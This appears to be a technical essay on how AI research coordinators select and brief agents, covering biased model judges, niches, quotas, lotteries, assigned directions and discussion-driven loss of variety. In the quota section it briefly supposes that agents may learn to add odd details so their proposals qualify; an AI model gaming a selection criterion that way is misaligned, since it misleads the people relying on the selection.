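A population of proposals can lose its variety when a coordinator chooses which ones to pursue. No laboratory can carry out everything its agents propose, so a judge usually scores the proposals and the coordinator keeps those with the highest scores. If one judge scores every proposal, even a slight bias against unusual work affects every choice. The effect grows when the chosen proposals become the starting points for the next round.

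### How a small penalty grows

Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are unusual and that they are as good as the other 80. The judge's scores follow a standard normal distribution, except that it marks every unusual proposal down by 0.5 standard deviations. This bias is modest, since the judge would still score a random unusual proposal higher than a random ordinary one 36% of the time.

The coordinator keeps the ten highest scores, which puts the cut-off at about 1.2. An ordinary proposal has an 11.4% chance of reaching it. An unusual proposal has to score 1.7 before the penalty, and only 4.4% do.

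ordinary proposals kept = 80 × 0.114 = 9.1

unusual proposals kept = 20 × 0.044 = 0.9

The unusual share has fallen from 20% to about 9%. If the ten survivors seed the next hundred proposals, and descendants are the same kind as their parents, the share falls to about 4% after the second round and 1% after the third. These are averages, and single runs vary. The first ten survivors have about a 40% chance of including no unusual proposal, compared with 10% under a fair judge.

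Average quality would not reveal the problem. The biased judge's ten proposals are on average less than 0.03 standard deviations worse than a fair judge's ten, because there are plenty of good ordinary proposals to replace the unusual ones. Milder selection slows the loss of unusual proposals. Keeping the top fifty instead of the top ten would leave their share at 14% after one round.

### Competition within niches

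MAP-Elites compares each candidate only with others in its cell. If the judge subtracts the same penalty c from every proposal in a cell, the order within that cell does not change:

s₁ − c > s₂ − c exactly when s₁ > s₂

Suppose the coordinator sorts the 100 proposals into ten niches of ten, with the unusual ones in two niches of their own, and keeps the best proposal from each niche. Two of the ten proposals it keeps will be unusual, no matter how large the penalty is.

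This works only if the niches separate the unusual proposals from the ordinary ones. If every niche held eight ordinary proposals and two unusual ones, the unusual ones would win about 9% of niches, the same share as with no niches. The bee proposal about moving hives between farms had this problem because it shared a niche with routine trials of mite treatments.

Applying the same quality threshold to every niche brings the penalty back. If the coordinator pursues only niche winners that score at least 1, the best of ten ordinary proposals passes 82% of the time and the best of ten unusual ones passes 50% of the time. Unusual proposals then fall from 20% of the winners to 13% of those pursued, or to 9% with a threshold of 1.5. The Yield metric in *IDEAgent* has such a threshold, so a system that maximises Yield reproduces the judge's bias. Using scores to choose which niche to build on next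 has the same effect. Setting a separate threshold for each niche avoids this, as does a minimal criterion that doesn't depend on taste, such as whether an experiment could disprove the idea.

### Whether model judges favour the obvious

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small experiments that would show whether a direction deserved more work. The models proposed 415, in sets of five. Each model then ranked every set without knowing which model had written it. The models tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, and their first choices were less likely than a random pick to be non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. A model's rankings also agreed more with those of models from its own provider than with those of other models, which matters if one company's models both write and select the proposals.

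The non-obvious experiments were labeled sound, valuable and new at least as often as the others, so low quality does not seem to explain their lower ranks. However, those labels came from models that also ranked obvious follow-ups higher. Kanke does not express the preference in standard deviations, so the half a standard deviation in the example is only an illustration.

Other studies suggest that the bias can take different forms. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and discuss novelty less than expert reviews do. *HindSight* (2026), which scores ideas by whether later papers matched them, found that model judges gave high marks to ambitious, broadly stated ideas that rarely matched later work. Such a judge might favour a proposal that only sounds unusual over a plainly worded one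 that is unusual. The *HindSight* measure is itself biased towards conformity, as is Tang and Yang's count of frontier keywords.

A judge can also narrow a population even if it doesn't prefer familiar work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that when reviews barely distinguish strong work from weak, they reward work that is easy to produce and fits the reviewer's criteria. Agents that learn from such reviews would have little reason to attempt anything harder.

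### What 6,749 scientists preferred

Human judges also narrow the set of proposals. Bao and colleagues took the research questions from 121,640 recent preprints and had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. They then asked the preprints' authors to rate five of the hypotheses for their paper. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

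The scientists preferred ideas like their own. When a scientist considered two ideas equally novel, feasible and probable, but one was 0.2 closer to the scientist's own hypothesis in embedding similarity, willingness to adopt the closer idea was about 0.26 points higher on a nine-point scale. Scientists also rated ideas similar to their own as more feasible and more probable, though less novel. Including those effects brings the advantage to roughly 0.45 points.

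They were also cautious. An extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, while one for novelty raised it by only 0.12. Biologists and medical researchers put more weight on probability than social scientists did. This caution can be sensible for someone deciding how to spend the next year, and scientists may be better at carrying out ideas close to their own work. But deciding what to adopt is different from deciding what a whole population should explore, and a panel that applied these preferences to every proposal would favour safe extensions of its members' research.

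Funders face the same problem. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) lists bias against risky and interdisciplinary proposals and low agreement between reviewers among the known limits of peer review. Disagreement threatens variety less than a shared bias does, because random errors do not push every choice in the same direction.

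These problems remain when a model makes the decision. The model judges that Bao and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with the scientists and gave most ideas a score in the upper middle of the scale. Telling them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. The judges did better when asked which of two ideas was more novel than when scoring each separately. The best judge then matched the scientist in 61% of pairs, up from 43%, but the judges' answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without altering its meaning.

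The reward model, a judge that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings, did better on feasibility and probability as well as novelty. In biology, it picked the idea the scientist rated higher for feasibility in 62% of pairs and for probability in 67%. As a rough comparison from a different task, two reviewers at the same conference agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. The reward model's accuracy measures only how well it reproduces scientists' ratings. It may have learned to rate familiar ideas as more feasible and probable, and a coordinator who used it as the only judge would apply the same learned preferences to every proposal.

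In the same study, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, proposed a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models. But all 26 models were less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, which claims that one thing has no effect on or relationship with another. Even the two models that could search the web rarely proposed one. Bao and colleagues attribute the gap to the shortage of null results in published research. Selection cannot supply hypotheses that the models don't propose, so a coordinator who wants null hypotheses has to ask for them.

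### Adding judges

The obvious remedy for a biased judge is to add others, but model judges make many of the same mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between nine models on a labelling task, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither paper tested research proposals,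 where agreement on a correct answer is harder to define.

Averaging the judges' scores can increase the effect of a shared penalty. Suppose half the variance of the scores in the first example is independent error by the judge. Averaging many judges removes that error and reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, but the penalty stays at 0.5. The penalty is then larger relative to the differences between proposals, and the unusual share falls to 6% in the first round instead of 9%. Kanke's results are consistent with this. The average of six judges' forecasts was more accurate than the forecasts of the agents that designed the experiments, even though the judges tended to favour the obvious experiments.

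Judges choose a more varied set of proposals when their preferences differ. Scientists from different fields each prefer ideas like their own, so their preferences partly cancel, although any caution they share would remain. Including both people and models on the panel adds another source of disagreement. The coordinator can preserve this disagreement by letting each judge choose a few proposals outright instead of averaging the scores.

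In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), researchers compared AI safety proposals. Counting only judgements they felt strongly about, their estimated agreement rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs. Some of the early disagreements came from misreading, which discussion corrects. Others were about whether a technique would work, and a coordinator who insists on consensus may lose the proposals that only one expert believes in. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the final test pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. That test included only pairs with a clear difference in score, so these figures are weak evidence about contested proposals.

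### Quotas and lotteries

The table compares several ways of choosing ten proposals in the first example, assuming that the scores measure quality perfectly apart from the penalty. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average proposal.

| How the coordinator chooses ten | Unusual share | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores from a fair judge | 20% | 1.7 |
| Highest scores from the biased judge | 9% | 1.7 |
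| Best in each of ten separate niches | 20% | 1.5 |
| Two places reserved for unusual proposals | 20% | 1.7 |
| Random draw from the biased judge's top 30 | 12% | 1.1 |

The quota does best here. It ranks the unusual proposals only against one another, so the penalty cancels, as it does within a niche. Even if the judge were right and the unusual proposals were half a standard deviation worse, reserving two of the ten places for them would lower the average quality of the ten by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

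With a quota, someone still has to decide which proposals count as unusual. If a model decides, it may overlook some of them, and agents may learn to add odd details so their proposals qualify. A quota therefore works best for a kind of proposal that is easy to identify, such as null hypotheses. Niches avoid this decision, but they give places to every category, including weak ones.

Partial lotteries choose some of the proposals at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most funders that use lotteries draw from all proposals above a common threshold. The judge's penalty then still determines which proposals enter the draw, as the last row of the table shows. A weak proposal can also be chosen over a clearly better one. The Swiss National Science Foundation limits this risk by drawing only among proposals that are close to the funding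 line and that its reviewers cannot reliably tell apart in quality.

Some evidence suggests that lotteries diversify the people funded. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports more diverse applicants, award holders and universities in the first three years of its scheme. Because the applicants changed as well, the draw may account for only part of the difference among award holders. Greater diversity among grant recipients also does not necessarily mean a wider range of research.

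Lotteries with sharp boundaries can be as arbitrary as the rankings they replace. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two grants. The top proposal wins one grant, and the next two enter a draw for the other. One extra point from a reviewer moves the fourth proposal into the draw, and its chance jumps from zero to one in three. In real data from two conferences and the Swiss funder, changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points. Goldberg and colleagues propose a gradual rule instead:

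chance = w × score + b, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The slope w sets how much scores matter, and b is chosen so that the chances add up to the number of places. With w = 2, two places and scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, b is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If a judge lowers the third proposal's score from 0.7 to 0.6, its chance falls only to 0.7. A smaller w weakens the effect of such a penalty but also gives more places to low-scoring proposals.

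### The cost of funding weak ideas

In the table, where the scores predict quality perfectly, the lottery lowers average quality by about 0.6 standard deviations. If the scores' correlation with eventual quality is r, the expected loss is about 0.6r, so a lottery sacrifices less quality when ideas are harder to judge before anyone tries them.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by having 43 researchers carry out ideas assigned to them at random within their preferred topics. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the results from 1 to 10. The last column shows the correlation between an idea's scores before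 and after execution.

| Source and measure | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Human ideas, excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas, novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| AI ideas, excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
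| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards, although the later differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed the method would work. Once they could see results, they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing requirements and weak experiments.

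For selection, the correlations matter more than the averages. With a correlation of 0.16, the highest of the overall figures, the lottery would lower quality by about 0.1 standard deviations instead of 0.6. An idea with a low score would have had nearly the same expected quality as one with a high score, which weakens the case for letting a judge discard unusual proposals.

However, the samples are small enough that a measured correlation of −0.09 across 24 ideas is compatible with a true value of about 0.3. All the ideas were also meant to be feasible within three months, so judges may still be useful for filtering out nonsense. Weak ideas are also expensive to pursue, since paying one person to carry out an idea cost about $2,700 at the study's rates, excluding computing costs.

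### Small trial experiments

A small trial can replace some of this guesswork. According to Ding and colleagues, the clearest successes of AI research systems come from using automatic checks to determine which results count. For example, FunSearch, which writes programs for mathematical problems, runs every program before accepting it.

In Kanke's study, a separate agent attempted all 415 proposed experiments, including those that the proposing agents had ranked last, with at most 45 minutes of computing for each. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 for a single agent and $24 for a team. At those rates, a laboratory could try 100 proposals for $300 to $500, well under the cost of carrying out one idea in the study by Si and colleagues. But a short trial produces much weaker evidence than the 100 hours of work spent on an idea in that study.

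Trying everything also seems to have found work that ranking would have missed. The auditing models rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's top choice was no more likely to be one of these than a random pick from its five. The top choice matched the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, but the experiment the agent had written first did about as well.

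If the coordinator keeps only the proposals whose trials succeed, non-obvious proposals can be penalised again. Each agent had to set a target result in advance, and the non-obvious experiments reached theirs less often. But half of the sound experiments that missed their target still provided useful evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. A coordinator who wants variety should therefore fund further work according to what a trial revealed, whether or not the prediction came true. Even then, short trials favour ideas that show results quickly, and they help little in fields where the smallest useful experiment takes a season or requires a clinical trial.

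## Dividing directions among agents

Before agents write anything, a coordinator can also influence what they work on. It can let them choose freely, give each one a topic, show all of them which areas are crowded, or let them read one another's work. *IdeaTaste* compares these four options using more than 90,000 proposals from six models.

### Four ways to brief an agent

The proposals cover four fields: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which are programs that learn to predict how an environment changes. Each agent could search papers published through 2025 and had at most 20 steps to write one proposal. Agents differed only in what they knew about their field.

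| Condition | What each agent received |
|---|---|
| FREE | A definition of the field |
| TOPIC | The definition and one topic |
| LANDSCAPE | The definition and a map: the 100 most common tasks, methods and task-method pairs in 2025 papers, with the share of papers on each |
| FRONTIER | The definition, one topic, and access to proposals from an earlier round |

The topics came from OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, and common topics went to more agents than rare ones did. In each field, 300 agents shared 146 to 177 topics. FRONTIER ran in two rounds of 150 agents, so only agents in the second round had earlier proposals to read.

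Four measures compare the proposals with papers from the same field that appeared between January and August 2026. Citation match uses the overlap between two reference lists:

overlap = papers that both cite / papers that at least one cites

It takes each proposal's highest overlap with any human paper and averages these to get a. Doing the same from the human papers' side gives b. The score is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either average is low. Citation diversity rewards proposals for reading enough and for reading different things:

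citation diversity = sufficiency × (number of different papers cited / total citations)

Sufficiency drops below 1 when proposals cite fewer papers than the average human paper does.

The two idea measures use the same part-by-part comparison as before, with more weight for unusual matches.

idea match = average share of a human paper's parts that its five nearest proposals contain

idea diversity = 1 − average share of a proposal's parts that similar proposals in its population contain

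Applying the same measures to the human papers, each compared with the others, gives a human level for each score.

### Why topics helped and the map did not

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in machine-learning systems, idea diversity was 16.9% when agents were free, 15.0% when they had the map, and 53.3% when they had topics and peers' work, compared with 85.0% for human papers. Idea match stayed low in the same three conditions, at 1.4%, 1.4% and 2.3%, compared with 13.6% for human papers. The results for three models in automated research show how much of the gain came from topics alone.

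| Condition | Diversity, Gemini | Diversity, DeepSeek | Diversity, Qwen | Match, Gemini | Match, DeepSeek | Match, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREE | 12.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| LANDSCAPE | 9.9% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| TOPIC | 62.2% | 55.8% | 59.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| FRONTIER | 63.3% | 73.6% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Human papers | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

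When the researchers repeated some of these runs, idea diversity changed by at most 2.2 points. Gemini's gain from reading peers' work is therefore too small to distinguish from variation between runs. DeepSeek's gain of 18 points is probably real. In the other three fields, reading peers' work changed Qwen's idea diversity by −0.6 to +3.8 points.

The map probably failed because every agent in a field received the same one. It showed which areas were crowded but gave no agent a reason to choose a different gap from the others. Even if a map made the model equally likely to choose each direction, independent agents would still sometimes choose the same one, and 100 proposals would cover only about 63 of the 100 directions in the earlier example. If the coordinator has a list of the directions, it can cover all 100 by giving each agent a different one.

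The human scores come from much larger sets, with 1,136 to 5,188 papers per field against 300 proposals. A larger set has more chances for repetition, so 300 human papers would probably score even higher on idea diversity. Set size also casts doubt on a result that favours the agents. With topics and peers' work, DeepSeek's citation diversity in machine-learning systems was 42.2%, three times the human level of 13.5%. But 5,188 papers in one field inevitably cite many of the same works, and a sample of 300 would repeat far fewer.

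The study's Claude and Gemini models, Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite, were the small, cheap ones in their families. Stronger models might make better use of a map.

### What the topics added

*IdeaTaste* also labelled the tasks and methods in DeepSeek's proposals on automated research. Each population in this comparison had 1,136 proposals, the same number as the human papers.

| Population | Tasks | Methods | Task-method pairs | Pairs shared with human papers | Pairs per document |
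|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREE | 36 | 103 | 710 | 299 | 6.8 |
| LANDSCAPE | 39 | 114 | 847 | 333 | 6.8 |
| TOPIC | 125 | 191 | 1,734 | 564 | 6.8 |
| FRONTIER | 192 | 220 | 3,441 | 889 | 10.4 |
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 | 2,871 | 5.2 |

FRONTIER's proposals have more distinct pairs than the human papers, partly because each proposal received twice as many labels as each paper. Only 29% of FRONTIER's roughly 11,900 pair labels are distinct, compared with 48% for the human papers.

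Free agents concentrated on a few subjects. Three tasks (testing AI agents, checking scientific claims and making AI scientists safe) made up 63% of their task labels, while the three most common tasks in human papers made up 23%.

These counts suggest that topics did more than spread agents evenly over the tasks they already favoured. With topics, the model worked on at least 89 tasks that never appeared in its 1,136 free proposals. For any one of these tasks, the chance of the model choosing it in a free proposal is probably below 1 in 380, the 95% upper limit. The extra variety came from the topic list, though, which contained only subjects that people already publish on.

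Topics changed the subject of the proposals more than they changed the kind of work proposed. In every field and condition, at least 99% of Gemini's proposals were for a new method, whereas the human papers included more benchmarks, empirical studies and other contributions.

Agents also tended to choose different approaches from human researchers when working on the same problem. One human paper dealt with models too large to fit in fast memory, whose parts have to be loaded repeatedly from slower storage. Its method was to retrain the component that chooses which parts to use, so that it would reuse recent ones. A proposal from Qwen left the model unchanged and tried to predict from the prompt which parts it would need. Another Qwen proposal matched the human approach, so the absence of an approach from one proposal doesn't show that the model can't propose it.

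### Whether matching human papers measures reach

Reach depends on what a model would propose unaided, while idea match depends on what people published in eight months of 2026. Under idea match, a good direction is a miss if nobody pursued it, and a direction the model proposes all the time is a match if one human paper shares it. *IdeaTaste* therefore treats matching as a description of researchers' choices, not a measure of scientific merit.

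Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100, the lowest of the six models. One possible reason is that vague proposals match more easily than specific ones.

Human papers also have advantages in this comparison. Researchers could read one another's work during 2026, while the agents could retrieve nothing published after 2025. Some of the human papers also continue earlier work by the same group. Four of the models might have seen 2026 papers in training, but this doesn't seem to have helped, since they reached 14% of the human level on idea match, compared with 26% for the two older models.

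The low scores are not mainly due to small populations. Increasing the FREE and TOPIC populations of Gemini and DeepSeek from 300 to the number of human papers in each field raised idea match slowly, and it levelled off well below the human level. The agents also weren't mostly repeating old papers. In the field of automated research, 4.2% to 6.3% of the content of DeepSeek's proposals, by weight, matched earlier literature, compared with 10.3% for human papers.

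The unmatched proposals could still be good directions that people overlooked. To check this, 11 experienced reviewers rated 192 documents without being told which were human papers. Each document received two reviews, and each row of the table covers 48 documents.

| Documents | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers that match a proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
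| AI proposals that match a human paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Human papers without a match | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals without a match | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

The unmatched AI proposals had the lowest ratings, but their overall rating was only 1.3 points below that of the matched ones. The difference was larger for expected success, but that is a prediction, and when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas, reviewers' earlier scores barely predicted the results. The blinding was also weak, because reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated and may have marked them down for it. The review therefore gives some reason to doubt that agents found many overlooked opportunities, but it can't rule out that they found a few.

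Idea match is a fair test of whether agents anticipate a research community. Testing reach would require comparing each population with a large sample of proposals the same model makes unaided, as the task counts do.

### Assigning directions when results have scores

The agents in *IdeaTaste* only wrote proposals. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let agents run experiments on a problem with a clear score, which was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct labels.

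Two teams of nine Claude agents worked on this problem, and agents in both could read one another's findings on a forum. In one team, each agent started with a different research direction, while the other team had no assigned directions. Claude sorted the ideas into eleven families of methods, and the researchers tracked the entropy of the mix. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions kept its methods varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

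Agents with assigned directions reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods. Variety seems to have helped the agents find better methods, but each condition had only one team, so luck may explain part of the difference.

According to Import AI (2026), a person gave each agent a short, deliberately ambiguous direction, such as combining two existing approaches. In early experiments, Wen and colleagues found that prescribing the steps often made agents perform worse. A coordinator should therefore choose the direction and let the agent decide how to pursue it.

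One objection to assigning directions is that nobody knows in advance which ones will be productive. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) proposes funding agents instead of assigning them directions. A person announces a broad aim and a budget, agents that lead labs decide whether to apply, and a panel of judges chooses among the applications. Some lead agents have instructions to avoid approaches others have taken, and some build on existing results.

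Asaria and colleagues tested the design with about 10,000 agents, counting the assistants in each lab. The first aim was to improve the pretraining of language models, and the labs converged on building a large model from a smaller trained one. One lab reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing, although other labs disagreed about a related claim. The convergence could be a sensible response to a promising idea or the same narrowing that Wen and colleagues saw in their undirected team. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with assigned or unorganised agents on the same computing budget.

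### What visible popularity does

Agents can influence one another without reading any proposals. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave 1,000 agents, each a fresh copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, the titles and abstracts of all 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent chose which papers to read in full. The agents belonged to ten communities of 100. In five communities, agents chose independently, while in the other five they chose in turn and saw how many earlier members had picked each paper.

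| Outcome | Independent | Saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Different papers chosen in one community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Different papers chosen across five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Agents that saw earlier choices picked fewer papers, which could by itself reduce coverage. To check whether the number of choices explained the concentration, Chupilkin randomly removed choices until every community had 1,404. He measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all papers are equally popular and approaches 1 when a single paper gets every choice. It was still higher in communities whose agents saw earlier choices (0.844) than in independent communities (0.754).

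Popularity mostly reinforced preferences the agents already had, since the two groups ranked the papers almost identically (correlation 0.953). Those preferences persisted even when agents worked independently, and all 500 independent agents passed over the same 24 papers.

Early chance also affected which papers agents chose. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers a false head start of five selections. Later agents chose these papers 60.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% when the same papers started at zero. Some of this gap arose because papers without a head start lost selections to papers that had one. The experiments concern reading lists, but a leaderboard of research directions could have a similar effect.

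### Discussion narrows ideas too

Of the five frameworks in Tang and Yang's study, the discussion-based one had the lowest breadth, even though its prompt asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Developers often have agents discuss a problem in the hope that different viewpoints will produce more varied ideas.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of discussion narrow ideas most. In each setting, groups of agents held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics, and each discussion produced one proposal. The main experiments used DeepSeek-V3 and measured variety with the Vendi score.

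Groups playing early-career researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08 for variety. Groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of the five arrangements, so giving agents different expert roles did not make their proposals more varied. The expert groups did score higher on quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge. Seniority alone doesn't explain the difference in variety, because when agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more variety than those playing junior ones. Chen and colleagues blame the expert groups' low variety on the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

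Larger groups added little diversity. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the total Vendi score rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, and the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

Having agents write down their ideas before talking gave the most variety at the start. Splitting them into small groups, with new members each round, revived variety partway through and kept agents criticising one another for longer. But small groups lowered variety with another model, o1-mini, and GPT-5.1's proposals stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement tested. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to how agents interact, but the GPT-5.1 result suggests that a model's training can also limit a group's variety.

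In the basic experiment of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds with no topic, goal or outside information. The agents kept using new words, but what they said changed little in meaning. The average cosine distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit were more diverse than agent discussions of the same topics and length, by 0.14 on a similar measure.

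Across 73 conditions, none of 13 kinds of intervention reliably produced a wider range of coherent ideas. The interventions included different prompts, more agents, a mixture of model families and random interruptions every 30 rounds. Raising the randomness of the model Phi-4 from the minimum to a very high setting multiplied its vocabulary by 36, but its diversity of meaning fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

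"Collapse" is a strong word for these results. The Vendi score, divided by the number of texts, fell by only 0.020 over the conversations, so they were mostly narrow from the start. A single model talking to itself showed a similar pattern, so the pattern didn't require interaction between agents. Unlike in most research, no experiment ever gave the agents an unexpected result. The study is better evidence against letting agents talk for longer than against letting them share findings.

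### When to work apart and when to share

Sharing seems to do less harm when agents have separate directions. In *IdeaTaste*, agents with their own topics could read peers' proposals and still produce ideas that were as varied as before, or more so. Both teams in Wen and colleagues' study used a forum, but only the team without assigned directions narrowed. Chupilkin's agents all had the same task and saw nothing about one another except popularity. The studies used different tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive, but a coordinator can easily act on it by assigning directions before opening a forum.

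The coordinator should assign tasks itself, because letting agents claim them by posting notes is less reliable. The two agents that built the same features within 13 minutes were claiming tasks this way. Agents should also write their first proposals alone, since a proposal takes little work and an agent can't easily ignore ideas it has already read.

Agents should keep scores private for longer than other information because an early lead can attract all of them to a direction, even if it isn't the best one. Suppose ten agents each test a different direction. Nine directions are equally good, and the tenth is better by one standard deviation of the random error in a single trial. If the agents compare scores after one trial each and all move to the leader, they choose the best direction 34% of the time. After four trials each, the chance is 67%, and after nine it is 90%. However, nine of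 the ten agents spend those trials on weaker directions. Waiting is most worthwhile when trials use few resources and give noisy results. Asaria and colleagues build in a similar delay by having their agents present results at periodic conferences, but they regard the best interval as an open question.

Agents can share failures and working code sooner. Reporting a failure saves other agents from repeating the experiment and doesn't give them a leading result to follow. The agents in *AutoScientists* share both successes and failures for this reason. On one task, they found seven further improvements to a program where a single agent found none, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. A failure report should describe what the agent tried, because a good direction can fail due to a faulty experiment.

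Some duplication is useful when a result needs checking. In the system built by Asaria and colleagues, several labs tested the same claim without exchanging messages and reached different answers. If they had seen one another's results first, they might have agreed too easily. Agents that check a result should receive the original claim and its evidence, but not the verdicts of other checkers.

An agent whose direction fails needs a new one, and if it looks on the forum, it will mostly find directions that others are already following. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* describes a prompt for this situation, with questions about whether the agent's work differs from its peers', which technical assumptions everyone shares, and how the agent could challenge them. Every agent receives the same questions, but the answers depend on its own history, so they may lead agents to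 choose different directions in a way that a common map does not.

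## Bringing in variation from outside the model

An agent that has run out of good directions can get a new one from a source other than its own model or its peers, such as an unfamiliar paper, a person's question or an unexpected experimental result. Exogenous variation is the difference between proposals that comes from these outside sources. It can extend reach by putting something into the prompt that the model would hardly ever have written itself. A coordinator can introduce it by giving each agent a seed, a piece of outside material that the agent must use in its proposal.

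### Settings that draw on the same model

Some popular ways of increasing variety add nothing from outside. Temperature is a setting that evens out a model's probabilities or makes them more lopsided. At temperature T, the probability of each fragment becomes proportional to

p^(1/T)

If two possible fragments have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. Unlikely fragments become more probable even when they are unsuitable, which helps explain why Phi-4's vocabulary grew sharply at a very high temperature while its range of meanings shrank. Some services also ignore the temperature setting. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, which should make a model repeat its most likely answer, 47 of 105 models varied as much as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

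Verbalized sampling asks the model to list several candidates with a probability for each. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses it in an agent that improves machine-learning programs. When asked for a single hypothesis, the agent usually suggested a small change to the learning rate, which controls how quickly training alters the weights. With verbalized sampling, it lists several hypotheses and a separate program draws one, because the model tends to pick the first it listed. Later in the search, the prompt asks for less likely hypotheses. The agent beat earlier systems on 16 of 22 tasks, but it also differed from them in other ways. Its list can include ideas that the model would seldom propose first, but they all still come from the model.

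In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a model adopts a random persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, before it suggests products. A person may have written the list of personas, but the model supplies everything the imaginary student knows. A real nursing student might mention a problem that nobody has written about.

Randomness from outside the model also needs meaningful content to make the output more varied. In Farmer's study, the repeated recipe requests each contained a different meaningless code, yet they gave the least varied results. By contrast, *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports that adding a random word or sentence to a prompt made the output more diverse. Using more random words produced no significant further gain, and the paper leaves open whether the method can produce truly novel ideas.

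### Sources outside the model

| Source | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random or distant papers | Problems and methods that the model would not have connected | Most of the connections are useless |
| Other model families | Different probabilities for the same ideas | Models share much of their training text and many preferences |
| Human questions and researcher profiles | Unpublished problems, skills and equipment | People's time, and the habits of their fields |
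| Random changes to code or parameters | Versions that no model would have chosen | Most random changes to code break it |
| Surprising experimental results | Facts that contradict what the model expected | The model usually chooses which experiments to run |

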